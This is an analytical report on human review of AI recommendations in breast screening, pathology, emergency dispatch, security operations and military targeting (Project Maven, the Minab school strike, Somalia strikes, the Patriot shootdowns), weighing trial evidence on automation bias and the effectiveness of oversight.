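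The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that could about equally well have landed in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. These are the results per 1,000 women before and after the correction:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
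| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the AI's advantage in finding cancers, and it turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The correction may well be right, since the researchers found almost no effect when they applied the same method to a made-up intervention that should have had none. But the conclusion about recalls depends entirely on the correction, which cannot account for unrecorded differences. PRAIM also has no figures on interval cancers yet.

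PRAIM is stronger than MASAI in one respect. It covered 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers, so its results are less likely to reflect the habits of one clinic. Both studies found that radiologists detect more cancers with AI, and together they are more convincing than either alone. Any organisation that tests a tool on live cases can avoid PRAIM's problem fairly easily by choosing at random which cases get the tool.

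### Reading a weaker study

Most evidence that vendors offer is much thinner than this. A fairly good example is Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of security analysts with and without an AI investigation tool. Analysts with the tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate, and 94% of participants came away with a more positive view of AI in cybersecurity. A buyer could ask the following about it:

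- **Who ran it?** The tool belongs to Dropzone AI. In Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study*, the company calls the study independent, but the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presents the report as the work of both organisations. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Dropzone AI had an interest in which scenarios and measures the study used.

- **How many cases were there?** The study had 148 participants but only two scenarios. That is enough people to show that analysts work faster with the tool on those two investigations. It says almost nothing about how the tool would do on a third.

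- **Which cases?** Both were simulated. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study looked at escalated alerts, where a person has to validate a malicious finding. It did not test how well the tool sifts thousands of harmless alerts.

- **What was the comparison?** One group used the AI tool, and the other worked by hand with standard products from Amazon and Microsoft. There was no group in which the AI worked alone, so the study can't show whether the analysts improved on the AI's own answers.

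- **What do the percentages mean?** If analysts without the tool were right 60% of the time, a relative gain of 22–29% would bring them to 73–77%. A gain of 22–29 percentage points would bring them to 82–89%.

The 94% figure measures satisfaction, not accuracy. The gains in speed are large enough to justify trying the tool, but not buying it. A centre could run a more useful test in a few weeks with 50 of its own old alerts, most of them harmless but some of them real attacks. It would randomly choose which analysts use the tool for which alerts, and would also have the AI work through all 50 alone.

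## Arranging human review of each case

Many organisations won't let even a well-tested system decide alone. They have a person approve each recommendation and count the approval as a safeguard. How much it protects anyone depends on how often the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations and how often the reviewer rejects right ones. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, r the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and q the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects too. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

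e × r > (1 − e) × q

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, removing 10 errors, but also overturns 1% of the 980 right ones, adding about 10. The organisation has paid for 1,000 reviews and still has about 20 errors. If the machine had got 100 wrong, the same reviewer would have removed 50 errors and added 9. Review therefore loses value as the machine improves, unless the errors that people catch are much more serious than the ones they add.

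### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook something because the machine did not flag it. Most experiments have studied the first kind of error.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made the ratings up. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

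| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is alarming, but it is the difference between results with right suggestions and results with wrong ones, so it includes the help radiologists got from the right ones as well as the harm from the wrong ones. The researchers also chose the 30% error rate, and a real product that bad would probably lose its users' trust quickly.

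Experience protected people better against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With so few readers in each group, one expert who resisted the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

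Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much advice changes people's judgements. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI's estimate. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

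One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. That figure understates the danger, because the 560 include every case where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, and this error could not happen in those.

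In 29 other cases the AI's advice corrected a mistake. At the 25% line, following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good. A laboratory that checked only the experts' average error would have missed this, because that error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The gap between 38 and 29 could be chance, and some experts would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, though there was no control group to show how many.

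Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. This formula fitted the experts' final estimates best:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × the expert's own first estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate

An expert who began at 20% and saw an AI estimate of 40% would thus move a little under halfway towards it. This isn't obviously a bias. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the expert, and the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave the AI too little weight. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI's bad estimates, though less far.

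The countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 wrong switches both with and without it, but the estimates after those switches were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review was thorough.

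*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* supports the same conclusion. Trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising an assessment after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their rating, the AI had often drawn their attention to something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

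### Overlooking what the machine did not flag

A reviewer given bad advice can check it, but when the machine flags nothing, the reviewer has no claim to check. The record of the case then looks the same whether the reviewer searched carefully or only glanced at it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a busy radiologist who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, signs it off quickly and misses a small tumour.

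People can miss large things when they are searching for something else. Conti and colleagues recount an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. The experiment didn't involve AI, but the marks an AI puts on an image direct attention in a similar way.

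Rarity makes this worse, because people who hardly ever find anything stop searching sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Reviewers in critical systems work at rates like these or lower. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reach analysts in the simplified centre are real, so an analyst who reviews 18 a day sees a real one about every six working days. If analysts also had to approve the filter's closures, they would see one real alert in about 330,000. Nobody can stay attentive when real alerts are that rare, so their approval of each closure would be almost worthless as a check.

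### Overruling the machine when it is right

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. Warren, Venton and colleagues studied it in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, with 39 months of follow-up. They compared the original pairs of human readers with a pair consisting of the original first reader and a Google AI. Cases went to arbitration at one centre when the pair disagreed, and at the other when either reader recommended recalling the woman. In arbitration, two people look at the images together and decide. The researchers had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases this way, showing them the AI's boxes on the images but not its scores.

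The table shows what share of the cancers at least one reader had flagged before arbitration, and what share the arbitrators then recalled:

| When the cancer came to light | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screening (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
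| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The pair that included the AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two people did, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The AI passed the test for non-inferiority, but women's cancers were not found noticeably earlier.

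The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, but they weren't careless. They also dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Accepting all of those recalls would have meant calling back about 25 healthy women for each extra cancer found, compared with about four under the arbitrators' decisions. The AI had also flagged some of the 93 cancers by luck. It had put its boxes entirely in the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location.

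Nearly all the cases looked alike to the arbitrators, since 93% of the women they considered had no cancer. The arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which this AI does not use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration with the AI. An arbitrator who saw no change since the last visit had a decent reason to dismiss the AI's mark.

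Even so, the AI's warning was informative. About 3.9% of the women whom the arbitrators cleared against its advice had cancer or developed it within the follow-up, compared with 1.6% of all the women. That risk is more than double the average but too low for a recall, so arbitrators who can only recall or clear a woman cannot act on it. Warren and colleagues suggest extra imaging or an earlier next appointment for some women, which seems a better remedy than urging arbitrators to trust the AI more.

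In the study, replacing the second reader with AI cut the number of readings by 46%, after allowing for images the AI could not process, but arbitrations to settle disagreements rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the overall time saving is about 40%.

### Alerts that did not change what people did

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested alerts in Copenhagen's emergency call centre. Software listened to each call and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the estimate passed a threshold, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

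Over the 16 months, the software caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers caught 77.5%. The trial's main comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They took about 1.7 minutes with or without the alert, while the software took about 1.4. In 22 cases, a dispatcher had the alert on the screen and still did not recognise the arrest.

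This trial's result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so it doesn't prove that alerts don't change behaviour, though people often cite it as proof. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10 points. Since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, following every alert would have added only 9.5 points.

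A likely explanation is that dispatchers learned that alerts were usually wrong, since about 82% were false. They also had no way to tell which ones were right because, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no reasons. Alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after many false ones, is a popular explanation, but it seems less likely here because the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day. The trial tested neither explanation. In the simplified security centre, with 505 alerts a day and over 99% of them false, volume and distrust would both be problems.

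Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, or 28 for each extra arrest. This would have raised the number of emergency dispatches by 2.7%, a fairly small increase. The service's managers should decide whether the extra arrests recognised justify the extra dispatches, and they can do so once, in advance. Instead, each dispatcher had to decide in the middle of a call whether to act on the alert.

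Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found no other randomised trial of any method for helping dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests in a literature search up to June 2024. A Canadian team has funding for a study in several call centres, according to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* Its tool shows how likely an arrest is and why, and the centres will alternate between periods with and without it. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are already using, piloting or evaluating AI, though the staff surveyed mostly wanted it to start with routine work such as transcription.

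### Design choices

An obvious defence against automation bias is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's advice. Conti and colleagues recommend this to protect independent judgement, but the evidence they summarise is mixed. Radiologists who read first and then consult the AI find more disease, but they take longer and may raise more false alarms. Those who see the AI's marks from the start miss less disease, raise fewer false alarms and work faster. For a team short of time, judging first on every case may not be worthwhile.

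Recording the analyst's first judgement also lets the organisation count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the opposite, as Rosbach and colleagues did. A security centre could get these counts with a tenth of the extra work by hiding the machine's verdict on a random tenth of its alerts until the analyst has recorded a judgement.

A common proposal is to show users how uncertain the AI is. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. These suggestions are not test results, and the radiologists in Agarwal's study did worse on uncertain cases when they saw the AI's probabilities.

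Explanations help most when a reviewer can check them faster than redoing the case. The university analyst rejected the agent's verdict within seconds after looking at one web request and seeing an ordinary picture file. A box on a mammogram is also quick to check, but a box in the wrong place can discredit a correct warning. The AI drew about 1.3 false boxes per case on the 93 cancers that arbitrators dismissed, compared with 0.5 on cancers in general. Fluent text is riskier because a reviewer can find it plausible and never open the logs. The pathologists also had explanations on their screens, including marked cells and example images, and still switched to wrong answers, though nobody tested whether they would have switched more often without the explanations.

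Time per case is easier to get right, because it only takes division. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), reviewers had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline marks or the AI's typical weaknesses, and liked this better. If careful checking takes two minutes per case, an organisation with 20 minutes should pick ten cases and admit that nobody reviewed the other 72.

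How rare real problems are among the cases affects how analysts review them. A filter that removes most harmless alerts should help analysts stay attentive, because they find something more often. But people who know that every case in a queue is suspicious may become more inclined to see a problem. These effects are a reason to distrust experiments with an unrealistic mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, studied how radiologists read a set in which half the women had cancer, whereas in English screening fewer than 1 in 100 do.

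Planted test cases make rare events more frequent for reviewers and measure how well reviewers perform. At airports, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and then tells the screener that it was a test. To test people who review AI recommendations, the organisation needs to plant wrong recommendations, to see whether reviewers accept them, and real cases with no flag, to see whether reviewers look for themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* offers a simple scoring rule from an experiment with trainee radiologists. An answer counts as automation bias if it matches the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion.

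A reviewer has to catch 30 planted cases in a row to show a miss rate below 10%, by the rule of three. At one a day, that takes six working weeks, which is practical. Staff should know that planted cases exist, and the organisation must remove each one before anybody acts on it. There is little evidence yet on how well planting cases works with AI, but even if it did not improve reviewers' attention, it would supply the rates used in the formula at the start of this section.

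### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely does the work unaided may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, that share fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without AI.

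The study was observational, as Sánchez stresses, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Patients were not randomly assigned to AI, so those examined without it in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors find less.

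Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the AI away again to see what happened. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it and after its removal. The researchers counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
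|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. This is reassuring, but the experienced doctors' rate after AI could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

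AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, using past records, so differences in talent could explain the result.

Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven, and it probably depends on whether people keep practising. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which dispatchers who had handled more than four cardiac arrests in six years were better at recognising them. Regularly handling cases without AI would preserve people's skill and show whether it is slipping.

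### What a reviewer needs

Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and others, according to which an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue undermines self-control, and so does a queue that is too long. For a particular review post, an organisation can turn most of this into four things that it can check:

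| The reviewer needs | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Take 20 past cases that the machine got wrong. Give an expert only what the reviewer's screen shows, and see how many errors the expert finds | Add the missing evidence to the screen, or stop sending cases that nobody can judge from it |
| Time | Time 30 careful, unhurried reviews and compare the average with the time that reviewers actually have | Review fewer cases, chosen by risk and partly at random |
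| Competence | Have the reviewer decide a set of known cases without the machine's output, and repeat this every few months | Train the reviewer, or limit the post to cases where people do better than the machine |
| Authority | Look up the last 20 times that a reviewer overruled the machine. See whether the decision stood, and how long it took to have any effect | Give the reviewer a control that works at once, and protect people who use it in good faith |

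If reviewers have never overruled the machine, the records can't show whether they have authority, because the machine may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving everything. Planting a wrong recommendation will show which is true. It will also test the reviewers' motivation, which no screen or staffing plan can guarantee.

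## Human approval at speed: military target selection

In military targeting, approving a wrong recommendation can kill people within minutes. Commanders want fast decisions because some targets move and the enemy shoots back. The main US targeting system, Maven, proposes targets and leaves the decision to people.

### From drone footage to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the project's two main parts. One is a set of image-recognition models that can pick out objects such as vehicles. Contractors trained these models on drone video and other aerial and satellite images. The other part is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, which brings many feeds together in one display. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018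 after protests.

These are the steps that analysts used to do and the help they now get:

| Stage | Analysts' work before Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Consult separate systems for each kind of data | One display combines drone, radar, satellite and text data |
| Analysing | Watch video for people and vehicles, and follow them | Software marks objects, tracks them and looks for routines |
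| Deciding | Compile and rank a list of targets | Software proposes and ranks targets, and people approve them |
| Acting | Forces carry out the strike | Forces carry out the strike |

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons in the 2026 war. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, this moves the automation from analysis to choosing an action. People in the older experiments coped worst with a failure once automation had made that move.

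By late 2026 Maven was close to standard equipment. Earlier that year, the deputy defense secretary wrote that it would become a "program of record", a status that gives it a lasting place in the military's plans. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

The next step is an AI agent that suggests targets to commanders. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports continuing concerns about how much power such software has and who governs it. The agents in security centres tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. A targeting agent could make the same mistake, with far worse results, if it found no record of a school and took that to mean there was no school. Nobody has published a test of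 whether targeting agents do this.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one target every 86 seconds:

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target

Approvers may have had more than 86 seconds per target, since several people can work at once and planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war. It is more useful to estimate the staff needed for proper checks. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working round the clock. With eight-hour shifts, that is 63 people.

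The first day was also a peak. US forces hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. At that rate, seven people on duty around the clock could have spent half an hour on each target.

An armed force that can strike 13,000 targets should be able to find 63 people to check them, although the reviewers would need the right training and access to the intelligence. So the number of targets doesn't make careful review impossible. Commanders decide how many reviewers to assign and how much time to give them.

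The stronger argument for speed is that some targets disappear. A missile launcher can drive away, and a person may stay in one place for only minutes. Withington, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, makes this case in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). Tracking someone through phone signals used to take intelligence agencies a very long time, and AI makes it much faster.

Because a building does not move, analysts can check it weeks before a war and again on the day of the strike, and a half-hour delay rarely matters much. An armed force could therefore reserve its fastest procedure for targets that move and require a fresh check of every fixed one.

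### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts reach at least 175. The mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

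US officials have told several news organisations that the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the military's internal review. EconoTimes summarises it as follows:

1. Military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show that the site had once been part of a Guards compound, Prospect reports.
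2. Maven included the site among the targets it recommended for the first day. It had cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes.
3. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much.
4. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

An intelligence analyst may have caught the mistake years earlier. According to Bloomberg's sources, the analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Shafirko (2026) relays this detail in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, published on the website of a Russian state broadcaster, which has an obvious interest in American errors. If the account is right, the problem was the missing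 connection, and a better model would have done little to help.

Former officials say that the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up, O'Connor reports. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since software that combines records correctly will still recommend a school if the record calls it a military base. GZERO Media says that people now tend to blame AI even where nobody has shown that it was used. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes that a person made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry's findings.

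Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the target databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The outdated record was therefore probably the original cause in Minab, and Maven probably spread the error faster and made it look more credible. It is unknown whether slower, manual planning would have caught it.

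A human reviewer could have prevented the strike only if they had seen something besides the recommendation and the record behind it, such as a recent satellite image. Several sources that repeat the same old label should count as one source. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of the X-ray they were examining as an independent opinion.

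The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November. In March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that an early inquiry had blamed a US "targeting error". The military then opened an independent investigation and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold the results until after the 3 November elections.

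### The case that AI makes targeting more accurate

Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, presents the military's case in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Maven can combine hundreds of intelligence sources, far more than a team could read in the time available. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. AI also protects aircrews by speeding up threat warnings, which used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now take two or three seconds, according to the general in charge of Air Force special operations.

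Supporters infer from this that AI also protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars, a British group that monitors harm to civilians, and The Intercept, a US news site, that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The argument has some merit, because a commander with more evidence should make fewer mistakes and software doesn't get tired after ten hours of watching video.

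Most of the published figures measure speed, and "accurate" can mean at least three things, including finding an object, knowing what or whom it contains, and hitting it. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly but the conclusion about the men was wrong.

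Even if AI makes targeting more accurate, more people can die if it also leads to more strikes. Suppose one target in 200 is a mistake. A force that strikes 1,000 targets then makes five mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force strike 4,000 targets, it makes ten. The number of mistakes falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises. Some of the extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives, but that would need separate evidence. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

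### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians appeared on 18 November 2026, in Airwars and in The Intercept, where it ran as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The analysis compares its records for the two years before December 2017, when Maven reached a base there, with the two years after. The date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

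| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change in the last row, from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to 31 or more of 153, is weak evidence because a difference of about that size could easily be due to chance.

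Much else changed in Somalia at the time. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Before then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

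The timing also suggests that Maven did not start the increase. The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definitions, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven came almost entirely in 2017, so the rate had more than doubled before Maven arrived. It then rose again to about 76 a year. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archive of earlier reporting, also shows that US strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year, and nearly all of that year came before Maven.

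The analysis therefore cannot separate AI's effect from that of the other factors. The Intercept acknowledges those factors and writes that significant conclusions are close to impossible because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI. Its claim that there is no evidence of AI having reduced harm is well supported. The same data also contain no good evidence that AI increased harm, though many readers will conclude from the headline that it did.

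Manson's book puts the detection accuracy of Maven's first models below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on footage from there. They also don't show how accurate the models of 2026 are.

The Pentagon could do a much better analysis by using its own records to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. It would also need honest counts of the dead. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025 and has announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian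 harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In an older case, soldiers approved a machine's mistake. Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

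The crew had about a minute to decide. Britain's inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The automation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but during the war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, many of them in view of several batteries. With so many chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a disaster. The security centre has the same base-rate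 problem, and in Patriot's case the operators' training also encouraged automation bias.

The comparison with Maven has limits. The Patriot crews thought a missile might hit them within seconds, so waiting seemed dangerous. Planners who approve a strike on a building are rarely in that position.

### What US policy requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may help find and rank potential targets. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every strike.

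The directive covers weapons. Maven does not fire any, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not govern how Maven produces a recommendation or how long a person must spend on it. The directive does cover a missile fired as a result, but if an officer has approved the target coordinates, the missile can meet the requirement whether the officer spent half an hour or five seconds on the decision. The laws of war still apply to the strike.

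The 2023 version was still current in September 2026, when Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* on a hearing before a human rights commission in Congress. The Pentagon's AI strategy did change in 2026, and it calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military processes around current AI. The strategy adds pressure for speed without adding a standard for review.

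Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who decides often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued for asking how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than concentrating on how autonomous it is.

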